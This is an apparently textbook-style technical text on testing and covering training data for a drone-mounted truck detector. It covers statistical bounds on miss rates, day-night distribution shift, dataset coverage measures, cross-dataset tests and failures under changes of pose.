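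When a detector misses nothing in a test, a simpler formula applies, called the rule of three. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of finding all of n independent trucks is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so a team that sees no misses in n trucks can be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is below about 3/n. For 300 trucks the limit is 1 per cent, while the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser limit of about 7 per cent. To support a claim of less than one miss in a million with the same confidence, the team would need to test the detector on three million independent trucks without a miss.

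### The same detector by day and at night

Hoeffding's inequality and the rule of three both assume that test cases come from the same source, in the same proportions, as the cases in use. Suppose that the truck detector misses 2 per cent of trucks by day and 40 per cent at night. If a share q of the trucks appears at night, then

overall miss rate = (1 − q) × 2% + q × 40%.

The team flew mostly by day, and only 1 per cent of its test images show night scenes. The detector misses 2 per cent of the trucks in day images and 40 per cent in night images. Since day and night images contain the same number of trucks on average, the overall miss rate on the test is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 40%, or about 2.4 per cent. When the operators start to fly half their missions at night, the miss rate rises to 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 40% = 21 per cent, almost nine times as high.

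The test was sound. With 10,000 independent trucks, Hoeffding's margin puts the true miss rate between 1.0 and 3.8 per cent, and the true rate is within that range for flights with 1 per cent of their trucks at night. A larger test set with the same mix would have narrowed the margin around 2.4 per cent, but it would not have moved the estimate closer to 21 per cent.

Reporting day and night separately would have exposed the problem, but the miss rate for a rare condition is estimated from few cases. If 100 of 10,000 test trucks appear at night and the detector misses 40 of them, the exact 95 per cent interval for the night miss rate is about 30 to 50 per cent. The corresponding range for the new flights is 16 to 26 per cent. In a test set of 1,000 trucks, only ten appear at night. If the detector misses four of them, the interval for the night miss rate widens to 12 to 74 per cent, and the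 range for the new flights to 7 to 38 per cent.

The team can also correct the overall miss rate for the new mix of day and night trucks without taking new pictures. The general method is importance weighting, which multiplies each case by its frequency in use divided by its frequency in the test set (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023, *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*). Here a night truck gets a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50 and a day truck about 0.5, and the weighted miss rate is 21 per cent.

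This method assumes that the right answer for a given image is the same in the test set as in use, and that every kind of image that occurs in use also occurs in the test set. If the test set had no night images, calculating their weight would require dividing by zero. Large weights also weaken the guarantee. In the bound that Breitholtz and Johansson derive for this method, the largest weight multiplies the term for sampling error, so a largest weight of 50 makes that term fifty times as large.

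Most importantly, the team has to know that the time of day matters and what the new mix of times will be. The condition that mattered could as easily have been rain, altitude or soil colour, and the overall score does not show which. Finding out requires a separate review of the conditions the pictures cover. A check that flags unfamiliar images in use can warn the operators, but it does not correct the 2.4 per cent figure.

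### A bound for a changed distribution

Often a team has plenty of labelled images from one distribution, the source, and only unlabelled ones from another, the target. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what it can still prove about the error on the target. Their theorem covers yes-or-no classifiers, such as one that decides whether a patch of an image contains a truck. For every classifier h in a family H, and leaving aside a term for sampling error,

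ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ · d(S, T) + λ.

Here ε_T(h) is the error on the target, which the team wants to know, and ε_S(h) is the error on the source, which a held-out test estimates. The divergence d(S, T) measures how differently pairs of classifiers from H can behave on the two distributions:

d(S, T) = 2 × the largest value, over all pairs h, h′ in H, of |P_S(h ≠ h′) − P_T(h ≠ h′)|.

The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H achieves. If no classifier in H works both by day and at night, λ is large, and training on day images does not guarantee low error at night.

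The proof compares h with the classifier that achieves λ, which we can call the joint best. On the target, h can be wrong only where the joint best is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of d, their rate of disagreement on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most d/2. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

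For the truck detector, the bound gives no usable number because day and night are so easy to tell apart. Let h be a classifier that labels every patch of a dark picture "truck" and no patch of a bright one, and let h′ be a classifier that never uses the label "truck". A network can express both. Their outputs match on every day picture but differ on every night picture, so d reaches its maximum of 2. The bound on the error at night is then 100 per cent plus the error by day plus λ, which holds for any classifier. Rosenfeld and Garg construct a similar case with circles and squares.

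The other terms in the bound are also hard to calculate. Calculating λ requires labelled target images, and a team that had those could measure its error on them directly. Searching all pairs of networks for the largest difference is not feasible, and an incomplete search can return too small a value, so the bound could be lower than the true error.

The sampling term is even worse. It is 4 · √((2v · ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m). Here m is the number of unlabelled images from each distribution, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and v is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. For a network, v is usually at least as large as the number of parameters. With 2.6 million parameters and 10,000 images, the term alone is roughly 287, but an error rate cannot exceed 1.

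Breitholtz and Johansson listed 25 published bounds of this general kind and found that none of the papers had calculated the value of its whole bound on data. They then calculated four themselves, on handwritten digits and chest X-rays under deliberately favourable conditions, and all four exceeded 100 per cent. Some dropped to informative values once the researchers used part of the training data to fix the starting point of the analysis. Even those values apply to an average over random variations of a network, not to the particular network a team deploys.

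Rosenfeld and Garg get a more useful result by not trying to cover every case. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the first one on source images and disagree with it as often as possible on unlabelled target images. If even the critic doesn't disagree with the first classifier much more often on target images than on source images, the true labels probably don't either, so the first classifier's target error is probably not much higher than its source error.

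In tests on eleven image datasets, the tighter version of the critic's bound held in 98.9 per cent of cases, against 12 to 30 per cent for the estimates from four earlier methods, which mostly overrated the classifier. The bound was loose, however, differing from the true error by 15 percentage points on average. These figures exclude networks trained to make source and target look alike, for which the bound held in only 75 per cent of cases.

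This method would help the truck team because a single night flight supplies the unlabelled pictures it needs, but the published version handles classifiers and would have to be adapted to boxes. It also assumes that the true labels are no worse for the model than the critic's labels. Rosenfeld and Garg state that no error bound under distribution shift is possible without assumptions.

### No free lunch

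The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, shows precisely why a classifier needs assumptions. Suppose three pictures outside the training set each either contain a truck or do not, which gives eight possible ways to label them. Whatever three answers a classifier gives, all three are correct under one labelling, two are correct under three labellings, one is correct under three, and none is correct under one. The average is 1.5 correct answers out of three. For any number of unseen pictures, every learning method does as well as a coin toss when averaged over all possible labellings. A detector does better than that only because its inductive bias happens to suit the world.

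The theorem does not show that learned detectors must fail on new kinds of image, because its average gives equal weight to labellings that no world would produce, such as one in which a truck turns into a non-truck whenever a single pixel changes. Real labels are far more orderly. Rosenfeld and Garg remark that if the truth were ever the worst case for a classifier, its accuracy would drop to zero, which hardly ever happens. Nor does the theorem weaken Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to a finished detector and a test drawn from the distribution of use. Whether the truck detector works at night still has to be measured.

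### Collecting ImageNet a second time

Recht and colleagues tried to build a second ImageNet test set just like the first by repeating the steps that had produced it. They took pictures uploaded to the same photo site at around the same time and showed them to paid workers in grids of 48, with instructions based on the original ones. The workers selected the pictures that showed a given kind of object. The share of workers who selected a picture, called its selection frequency, gives some idea of how easily people recognise the object in it. Recht and colleagues chose 10,000 pictures whose selection frequencies matched those of the original set.

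All the classifiers they tested did worse on the new pictures, mostly by 11 to 14 percentage points.

| Classifier | Original test set, % correct | New test set, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 |
| PNASNet, the best on the original set | 82.9 | 72.2 |

Chance cannot explain this, because at 10,000 pictures the margin is about one point. Years of tuning on the original pictures might have. But then the latest classifiers, which had had the most tuning, should have gained least on the new set, and the reverse happened. Recht and colleagues fitted the line

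new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2,

so each extra point on the old pictures came with slightly more than one on the new. They could not rule out that tuning had cost every classifier about the same amount. Their main suspect was the distribution, and they had direct evidence that it mattered. From the same pool of candidates they built another test set out of the pictures with the highest selection frequencies, and on it the average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original set. The choice among correctly labelled pictures had moved the result by about 14 points.

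Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. When only about ten workers judge each picture, a hard picture sometimes gets a high selection frequency by chance. The pool of candidates contained many hard pictures, so a fair number entered the new set this way. When Engstrom and colleagues showed both sets to 40 workers per picture, the average selection frequency was 85.2 per cent for the original set and 80.7 per cent for the new one. After they corrected for this bias, 3.6 (± 1.5) points of the average 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

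Some of the drop may not reflect real mistakes. Many ImageNet pictures show several objects but carry one label, so a classifier that names another object in the picture is marked wrong. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (Anzaku et al., 2024) cites an estimate that 30.0 per cent of the original pictures and 34.4 per cent of the new ones have this problem. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the drop to such pictures. On the cited estimate, however, their larger share among the new pictures could by itself account for at most 4.4 points of the drop, even if the classifiers got all the additional ones wrong.

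These corrections show that the classifiers are better than the raw drop suggests, but they are much less help to someone relying on the original score. The flaw that Engstrom and colleagues found is itself a difference in distribution, which a careful team introduced while trying to avoid one and could not see in its own data. It lowered scores by about eight points, several times the margin of error for a test of that size. A truck team that collects its test pictures one year and flies the next is unlikely to match conditions more closely. The ranking changed much less than the scores. PNASNet slipped from first to third and AlexNet stayed in 64th, so the old test remained a good guide to which classifier to choose.

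Accuracy on the original pictures has since risen. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 89.3 per cent for a network trained on other image collections, with only a simple final layer fitted to ImageNet. On the 2019 line, that would correspond to about 79 per cent on the new pictures, still below PNASNet's score on the original ones. But this estimate extrapolates from classifiers that scored at most 83 per cent on the original pictures, and a network with much broader training data may well score above the line.

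## Coverage of the training set: number and variation of examples

The truck detector misses 40 per cent of trucks at night, and its training set contains few night pictures. Adding 50,000 pictures from noon flights would hardly help, and adding 50,000 from one night over one road might not help much either. To plan its next flights, the team has to know which conditions and combinations of conditions its pictures already contain.

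### Coverage of a stated domain

Images differ in factors such as lighting and orientation. Coverage is the extent to which a dataset contains the values of these factors, and the combinations of values, that occur in use. To measure coverage, designers must state the conditions of use, which engineers call the operational design domain (ODD). *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition from the engineering society SAE, in which the ODD is the set of conditions in which designers intend a driving system to work, including limits on weather, place and time of day. The truck team might write its ODD as "roads in one province, from 100 to 300 metres up, between dawn and dusk, without snow".

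The same training pictures can cover one operational design domain (ODD) well and another badly. If the training set has too few night pictures, the team can collect more or exclude night flights from the ODD. Changing the ODD is cheaper, but it works only if the operators then do not fly after dark.

An ODD is always coarse, because nobody can specify images pixel by pixel. Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch suggest recording in many real situations, so that details nobody thought of enter the data by chance. The world also changes after the recording, and many detection datasets, for instance, contain no electric scooters.

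Coverage is easy to confuse with four other properties of a dataset:

- **Size** is the number of pictures. A hundred thousand pictures of trucks on dry roads at noon make a large set with poor coverage.
- **Representativeness** means that each condition has the same share in the dataset as in use. A random sample of 1,000 trucks from real flights is representative, but a type that accounts for one truck in 5,000 has an 82 per cent chance of being absent from it. A set with equal numbers of day and night trucks covers both conditions, but it does not represent an operator who rarely flies at night.
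- **Class balance** means equal numbers of objects of each class. Streets are not balanced. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of wheelchair users, who are much rarer than walking pedestrians, so a representative set will contain few of them.
- **Label quality** is the correctness of the boxes and class names. If a labeller overlooks a truck in a night picture, the picture still counts towards coverage of the night, but training then penalises the detector for finding that truck.

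A set can do well on several of these and still have a gap. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (Cappi, Chapdelaine et al., 2020) describes a set of pictures in which every cat is indoors by a food bowl and every dog is outdoors against greenery. Even with equal numbers of both animals and perfect labels, a classifier could learn to call anything on a green background a dog, because the set has no pictures of cats outdoors.

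### Counting combinations

Accidents often involve several conditions at once. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* (Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a camera that failed to recognise a white truck. White trucks are common and easy to see on dark asphalt, so a detector may fail on one only when the background is also pale.

Suppose the truck team distinguishes 5 lighting conditions, 6 sizes in the image, 12 orientations, 10 backgrounds and 20 types of truck. The number of full combinations is

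5 × 6 × 12 × 10 × 20 = 72,000.

The team cannot collect and label several pictures of each. It can instead ask for every pair of values, such as "dusk" with "tanker" or "sand" with "facing north". Adding up the products for the ten pairs of factors gives

30 + 60 + 50 + 100 + 72 + 60 + 120 + 120 + 240 + 200 = 1,052.

One picture of one truck contains ten of these pairs, so even fewer trucks are needed. There must still be at least 240, because 12 orientations and 20 types form 240 pairs and each truck has only one orientation and one type.

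| Factors taken together | Combinations of values | Trucks needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 20 |
| 2 | 1,052 | 240 |
| 3 | 9,820 | 2,400 |
| 4 | 43,200 | 14,400 |
| 5 | 72,000 | 72,000 |

The general measure is t-way combinatorial coverage, where t is the number of factors taken together. In the notation of Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, it is

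CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|,

where Dᵗ is the set of t-way combinations that occur in the dataset D, and Uᵗ is the set of all valid ones. A truck set with 789 of the 1,052 pairs has a 2-way coverage of 75 per cent.

The idea comes from software testing, where nearly every failure depends on only a few settings. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, applied it to 7,489 tests that engineers had written for spacecraft software with 82 settings. Although the engineers had not aimed at coverage, the tests included every combination of values for 82 per cent of the pairs of settings. The other 18 per cent were each missing at least one combination.

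A software fault of this kind appears whenever the combination that triggers it occurs, so one test of that combination is enough to find it. But Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* that a model learns from repeated examples, so a combination that occurs only once may have no effect on it. The 240 trucks are therefore the minimum needed to show the model every pair, and probably far too few for it to learn them. The paper's pilot study, which used simpler learning methods than neural networks, found that uneven frequencies sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it, and that adding data did not always remove the effect.

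### Comparing the training set with the images in use

The team may not be able to list every valid combination, but it can compare two sets of pictures. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed a measure for this, which Cody and colleagues write as

SDCCᵗ(D_T, D_S) = |Dᵗ_T \ Dᵗ_S| / |Dᵗ_T|.

Gaps in a training set's coverage can be measured as the share of value combinations seen in use that are missing from the training set. If a month of flights contains 500 different pairs of values and 50 of them never occur in the training set, the share is 0.1.

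Cody and colleagues tested the measure on handwritten digits. They took 10,000 images, trained a network on 9,000 of them upright, and tested it on all 10,000 rotated by 15 to 90 degrees. They described each image by four factors: which digit it shows, whether that digit has a closed loop, how much ink it contains, and a region number that a second network assigned based on the image's general appearance.

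| Rotation, degrees | Accuracy, % | Training pairs missing from rotated images, % | Rotated images' pairs missing from training, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 95 | 4 | 7 |
| 30 | 75 | 6 | 5 |
| 45 | 44 | 9 | 10 |
| 60 | 27 | 15 | 7 |
| 75 | 20 | 25 | 7 |
| 90 | 17 | 28 | 9 |

Cody and colleagues conclude that coverage correlates with error, which is true of the third column. But a team that wants to know what its training set lacks would look at the last column, which barely changes while accuracy falls by 78 points.

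The measure did better at sorting individual images. At 45 degrees, the network got 49 per cent right among images whose pairs all occurred in training, and 18 per cent among the rest. But at 90 degrees, more than two thirds of the images counted as covered, and the network got only 21 per cent of them right. Rotation itself was not one of the four factors, and the correlation disappeared when the researchers left out the region number, the only factor that changed strongly with rotation. A coverage figure of 100 per cent therefore applies only to the listed factors. If dust on the lens matters but the truck team never listed it, adding dusty pictures will not change the figure.

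Continuous factors such as orientation cause another problem, because the team has to divide them into bins. With twelve orientation bins, each spans 30 degrees, and a set can count as complete even if every truck points exactly along the middle of a bin. With 24 bins, the same pictures would cover at most half of the orientations, and the number of full combinations would double to 144,000. *Training-Free Metrics for Synthetic Object Detection Data* (2026) describes a measure of dataset quality for which people choose both the factors and the bins. The factors that best predicted detection scores differed between collections. On some it was the number of objects per image, on others the object class, and on two driving and general collections a combination of three factors.

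What "every pair" means also depends on how the team divides its factors, as *M$^3$-Test* (2026) points out for tests of programs that answer questions about images. If the truck team merges lighting and background into one "scene" factor with 50 values, the number of pairs rises from 1,052 to 2,332, because each pair of scene and truck type now fixes three conditions. The team could report full pairwise coverage with either version.

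### A 20-minute video

A drone camera that records 30 frames per second for 20 minutes produces 36,000 frames. The neighbouring frames are almost the same picture. Suppose the video shows 30 trucks, each for 1,200 frames. For estimating a miss rate, a standard formula for clustered samples gives the equivalent number of independent cases:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ).

Here n is the number of frames, m the number of frames per truck, and ρ the correlation between the detector's errors on two frames of the same truck. If ρ is 0.5, the 36,000 frames are equivalent to about 60 independent cases, and if ρ is 1, to 30. The true figure is lower still, because all 30 trucks were filmed in the same afternoon light, by the same camera, on the same stretch of road.

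The formula concerns tests, but near-copies are also of limited use in training. They produce nearly the same gradient, so they mainly give one scene more weight in the loss. A drone that circles a truck does add variation by recording it in all twelve orientations, but all the frames from that flight show the same lighting condition.

Near-copies do the most damage when the team splits its frames at random. If 80 per cent go into training and 20 per cent into the test, 96 per cent of the test frames have an immediate neighbour in the training set, a thirtieth of a second away. The detector can then score well by recognising trucks it has already seen. Cappi and colleagues ask developers to keep consecutive frames of a video in the same set. Abrecht and colleagues cite Cityscapes, a collection of German street scenes, which puts all the images from each city in one set.

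Even with a clean split between training and test images, test scores are a poor guide to how a detector will perform on other images if all the pictures come from one source. In *Diffuse the object, keep its label* (2026), detectors trained on generated images nearly all scored at least 0.99 on held-out images from the same generator, while their scores on real photographs ranged from 0.05 to 0.62.

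### Why rare cases keep appearing

Even if all 72,000 combinations were equally common, the team would have to record about 850,000 independent trucks, on average, to see every combination at least once. In practice, some combinations are thousands of times rarer than others.

A formula that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates how much is still missing from the training set. If N₁ kinds of truck occur exactly once in a random sample of n trucks, the chance that the next truck is of a kind not yet in the sample is about N₁/n. Suppose the team sorts 10,000 trucks into kinds, such as "tanker, half under a tree, at dusk", and finds 120 kinds with a single example. Then about 1.2 per cent of the trucks on future flights will be of a kind the set does not contain.

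How fast this share shrinks depends on how the frequencies fall off. Suppose the k-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/kᵃ, with a greater than 1. After n trucks, the missing kinds are mostly those with frequencies below 1/n, and their combined share falls roughly as n^−(1−1/a). For a = 1.5 the exponent is −1/3, so ten times as many trucks would reduce the missing share from 1.2 to about 0.6 per cent. The number of kinds in the set would grow more than fourfold, and further flights would keep adding new ones.

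Abrecht and colleagues call such distributions heavy-tailed and warn that their rare events cannot be neglected. In safety engineering, risk is how often an event happens multiplied by how much harm it does, so a rare event with severe consequences can matter as much as a common one with mild consequences. Ordinary training, however, gives an example of either event the same weight.

### More pictures from the same source

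When the test images come from the same source as the training images, more data usually lowers the error along a flattening curve. Researchers often fit it with

E(n) ≈ E_∞ + c · n^(−b),

where E_∞ is the error that remains however many pictures of this kind one adds. With b = 0.3, ten times as many pictures would halve the part of the error that can shrink. The values of b and E_∞ differ from task to task. The truck team can estimate its own by training on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 of its pictures and plotting the miss rates.

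Measurements on robots show similarly slow gains. *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025) reports how often robots succeeded at tasks seen from a new camera angle. Increasing the number of training environments from 100 to 10,000 raised the success rate from 27 to 43 per cent. With 10,000 environments, increasing the number of variations of each scene from 5 to 20 raised it from 38 to 48 per cent. Neither comparison separates the effect of number from that of variation, because the added images were also different.

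*Prompt the Unseen* (2025) compared two ways of reducing the training data of a model that links images and words by the same amount. One dropped whole classes, and the other kept every class but with fewer images of each. At every size from 50 per cent of the original data down to 1 per cent, the model that kept every training class was better at naming classes it had never seen.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

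In 2011 Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros tested whether well-known datasets were interchangeable. According to *Assessing Dataset Bias in Computer Vision* (2022), they chose cars and people, two classes that all the datasets contained, then trained on one dataset and tested on the rest. Performance dropped sharply, although the datasets were all supposed to show the same visual world.

*Unsupervised Domain Alignment to Mitigate Low Level Dataset Biases* (2019) gives uncorrected scores for person detectors tested on the collection they were trained on and on four others. The detector trained on SUN09 had an average precision of 69.6 per cent on SUN09 and a mean of 48.1 per cent on the other collections. The Caltech101 detector had the highest score on its own collection, 100 per cent, but the lowest mean on the others, 20.5 per cent. The detector trained on the 2007 PASCAL pictures had the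 lowest score on its own collection, 56.3 per cent, but did almost as well on the others, with a mean of 56.0 per cent.

Better networks have not removed the gap. *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) repeated the test with features from a deep network and concluded that such features alone could not be expected to solve the problem. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) used much larger collections from the web and found that, on each collection, the network trained on that collection still had the lowest loss. The paper measured loss on a general training task because the collections share no labels.

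Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, ran the comparison for object detectors by training the same design on each of four datasets and testing each trained detector on all four. COCO and Objects365 contain varied everyday scenes. Cityscapes and BDD100K contain pictures taken from cars, and BDD100K includes night, rain and snow. The table gives average precision on COCO's scale of 0 to 100, counting only the classes that the training and test datasets share. The test sets differ in difficulty, so the figures are best compared within a column.

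| Trained on | Tested on COCO | Tested on Objects365 | Tested on Cityscapes | Tested on BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 37.6 | 4.6 | 20.6 | 13.1 |
| Objects365 | 28.6 | 19.8 | 26.8 | 10.3 |
| Cityscapes | 1.5 | 2.0 | 40.2 | 2.5 |
| BDD100K | 1.9 | 10.2 | 27.5 | 29.8 |

(One passage in the paper reads its table the other way round, but the table's headings and the abstract agree with the direction given here.)

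On every test set, the detector trained on the same dataset scored best. The two driving datasets suggest that coverage matters a lot. The BDD100K detector, which was trained on images from several kinds of weather, scored 27.5 on Cityscapes, while the Cityscapes detector scored only 2.5 on BDD100K. Cityscapes is also much smaller, so the experiment does not separate the effect of variation from that of size. Differences in class names explain little, since scores rose by only 1.2 to 3.6 points when Chakraborty and colleagues also accepted labels with a similar meaning. They trained one detector per dataset, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

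### Unseen combinations of familiar values

The truck team will never photograph all 72,000 combinations, so it matters whether a detector trained on tankers at noon and vans at dusk will also find a tanker at dusk.

Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, tested this with image classifiers. One of their datasets has computer-generated street scenes showing five car models from five ranges of angle, or 25 combinations. They held out five combinations, so that each model and each range of angle was missing exactly once, and trained networks on increasing numbers of the other 20. The total number of training pictures stayed at 3,400, so doubling the combinations from ten to 20 halved the pictures of each from 340 to 170.

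The networks had to name both the car model and the angle. As the number of combinations in training grew, accuracy on the held-out combinations rose substantially, while accuracy on new pictures of the combinations seen in training fell somewhat. Madan and colleagues chose the figure of 3,400 by adding pictures until accuracy on the held-out combinations stopped improving. More pictures of the same combinations did not help after that, but replacing some of them with pictures of other combinations still did.

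Accuracy rose even when the researchers started with the angles nearest the missing ones and added ever more distant ones, so the benefit of covering a larger share of the grid does not come only from including closer angles. The results were similar on five other datasets, including photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable, and with several network designs. Two separate networks, one for the model and one for the angle, did much better on unseen combinations than one network that shared its layers between both tasks. However, the pictures were simpler than a drone's, and the networks did not have to find the objects.

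Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, asked how few combinations can be enough. They too found that more pictures of the same combinations did not help with new ones, while more values and more combinations did. They also proved that two combinations per value suffice if the network represents an image as a sum, with one part for each factor. For type and lighting, this means

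u(tanker, dusk) = u(tanker) + u(dusk),

where u is the list of numbers by which the network represents the image. The unseen case then follows from three familiar ones:

u(tanker, dusk) = u(tanker, noon) + u(van, dusk) − u(van, noon).

If all five truck factors added up in this way, 49 well-chosen combinations would determine the other 71,951. But networks do not necessarily represent factors this way, and in the experiments they did so only when training already included many values and combinations. Large networks trained on general image collections did so only in part, and their accuracy on new combinations was above chance but far from perfect. Uselis and colleagues had even made the task easier by using the test images to choose the best version of each network.

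These results suggest that the team needs far fewer than 72,000 combinations, but they don't show what number between 49 and 72,000 is safe. A reasonable plan is to cover all the pairs with many examples of each, hold some combinations out of training, and measure the miss rate on those. If the miss rate is much higher than on familiar combinations, the team needs more combinations in the training set.

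The team can also use such measurements to decide where to fly next. In *Gaussian Process Assisted Meta-learning for Image Classification and Object Detection Models*, Flowers, Franck and colleagues (2025) varied the mix of seasons, times of day and places in the training data and recorded how well the resulting models did. They fitted a statistical model to these results and used it to choose the conditions under which to collect more data. In their tests, which included detecting aeroplanes in aerial images, this improved performance more than choosing conditions at random.

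### What the Dataset Definition Standard asks for

Cappi and colleagues wrote the *Dataset Definition Standard*, a set of guidelines they call a work in progress. They come from the French rail operator SNCF and from suppliers to the aircraft and car industries. They ask developers to define the ODD before collecting data, name the variables that describe it, and link the training and test sets to it. Every operational situation must be "sufficiently represented", though they admit that it is difficult to determine how many pictures that takes. Experts must check a sample of the labels. The test set must not be used for training, and it must stay secret until developers have fully validated the model.

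An appendix lists conditions under which a camera on a train has to recognise signals. Most conditions have two or three levels, such as "strong", "low" and "no" fog. Even without the entries for stray lights and objects that block the view, the list allows about 4.7 million combinations. Some are impossible, such as a clear sky in a tunnel, but the rest are still too many to collect examples of each.

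Several of the demands conflict, most importantly those for realistic proportions and for enough rare cases. If one truck in 10,000 is burnt out, a set with realistic proportions needs a million trucks to include a hundred burnt-out ones. Cappi and colleagues resolve this conflict by requiring the expected proportions in the test set that estimates performance in operation, while allowing the training set to contain far more of the rare or critical cases.

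This solution has a price on both sides. In a training set that is half night pictures, one point less error at night makes up for one point more by day, even if the operator flies at night once in a hundred missions. And a realistic test set gives only a vague estimate for each rare case, as it did for the night trucks. Cappi and colleagues allow extra tests for difficult situations, but the results have to stay separate. For the main test they give a formula for the highest plausible error rate,

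p ≤ p̂ + √(2p̂ · ln(1/δ) / n) + 2 · ln(1/δ) / n,

where p̂ is the measured error rate, n the number of test cases and δ the accepted chance of being wrong. With 10,000 trucks, a measured miss rate of 2.4 per cent and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 2.8 per cent. Like Hoeffding's inequality, the formula assumes independent cases from the distribution of use, so adding a few hundred difficult pictures to the same set makes it invalid.

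The guidelines also ask for data from the same camera and processing steps that the system will use in operation, or as close to them as possible. Poor sensor data can make a model fail, as Vasankari (2026) reports of a model for sonar images in *War Machine Learning*, a dissertation on military uses. But following this guideline strictly would rule out most existing pictures, and Abrecht and colleagues argue that images from several kinds of camera, used carefully, can add useful variation to the training set.

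The rule that developers should remove outliers is the hardest to reconcile with coverage. Cappi and colleagues define an outlier as data irrelevant to the operational domain, such as readings from a faulty sensor. But they also propose tests with degraded images from failed recordings, and their appendix lists dirt on the windscreen, plastic bags and flying tarpaulins among the things that may hide a signal. A program that deletes whatever looks unusual would remove images of burnt-out trucks or from muddy lenses along with corrupted files, so someone has to check the deletions against the ODD.

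## Changes in the object: type, size and orientation

The truck team's drone has always flown with its camera pointing straight down. Now the operators tilt the camera forward to see further along the road. The new pictures show the trucks' sides and windscreens as well as their roofs. Distant trucks cover only a few pixels, and the wider view includes types of vehicle that never used the stretch of road filmed before. Any of these changes can make the detector fail, and each needs a different remedy.

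### Shifts, turns and new surfaces

Many detectors process pictures with convolutions. A convolutional layer moves a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture x and computes at each position

out(i, j) = Σ w(a, b) · x(i + a, j + b),

where the sum runs over the cells (a, b) of the filter w. The weights are the same everywhere, so a truck 40 pixels further to the right produces the same response 40 pixels further to the right. The team therefore doesn't need pictures of trucks at every position in the frame. This tolerance is only rough, because most networks thin out the grid between layers, for example by keeping every second value. A shift of one pixel then changes which values remain.

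Convolution does not make a network tolerant of rotation. A filter that responds to a horizontal edge does not respond to a vertical one, so the network has to learn other filters for a truck that has turned by 90 degrees. If the camera points straight down, the team can easily supply the examples, because rotating a picture of a northbound truck produces a picture of an eastbound one. Adding altered copies like this to the training set is called data augmentation.

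When the camera tilts, the truck turns in depth relative to it, and new surfaces come into view. Rearranging the pixels in a picture of a truck's roof cannot produce its windscreen, so the network can learn what the windscreen looks like only from pictures taken at other angles or from computer models. Amro Abbas and Stéphane Deny tested 37 networks on rotated objects. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) summarises their results. Networks trained on rotated copies of pictures did well when the test picture was rotated in its own plane but still did badly when the object turned in depth.

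### Thirty objects in random poses

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) varied only the pose of 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus and a fire truck. They rendered detailed computer models of the objects against a plain background and gave the pictures to Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet. It classified 83 per cent of the ordinary views correctly, compared with 77 per cent of ImageNet photographs, so the artificial look of the pictures was not the problem.

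Then they randomly rotated the objects in all directions and moved them within the camera's view. For the median object, the classifier was right in 3.09 per cent of the poses. This figure reflects distance as well as orientation, because many of the random poses put the object far from the camera, and the correct answers were concentrated among the near ones. Accuracy differed by only about 2 points between bright and dark scenes, but this does not show that lighting is harmless, because accuracy was already so close to zero that it had little room to fall.

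In a second test, Alcorn and colleagues started from poses that the classifier had got right and changed one property at a time to random new values.

| Property changed | Errors after the change, % | Smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 42 | 2 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49 | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance from the camera | 81 | 5.4% of the object's area in the picture |
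| Turning left or right (yaw) | 69 | 10 degrees |
| Tipping forwards or backwards (pitch) | 83 | 8 degrees |
| Tipping sideways (roll) | 81 | 9 degrees |

All the figures are medians. Shifts caused the fewest errors, as expected of a convolutional network, but still many. The very small changes in the last column probably exaggerate the problem for a bus standing upright on the road. The starting poses came from the random search, where the classifier was rarely right, so many must have been close to poses it got wrong.

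Alcorn and colleagues also tested an object detector, YOLOv3, trained on COCO. They gave it poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence, for the 13 objects whose classes occur in both training sets. YOLOv3 got 75.5 per cent of them wrong too, which shows that the two networks had many failures in common despite being trained on different photographs. The figure is not YOLOv3's error rate over all poses, because these poses were chosen for having been misclassified by Inception-v3.

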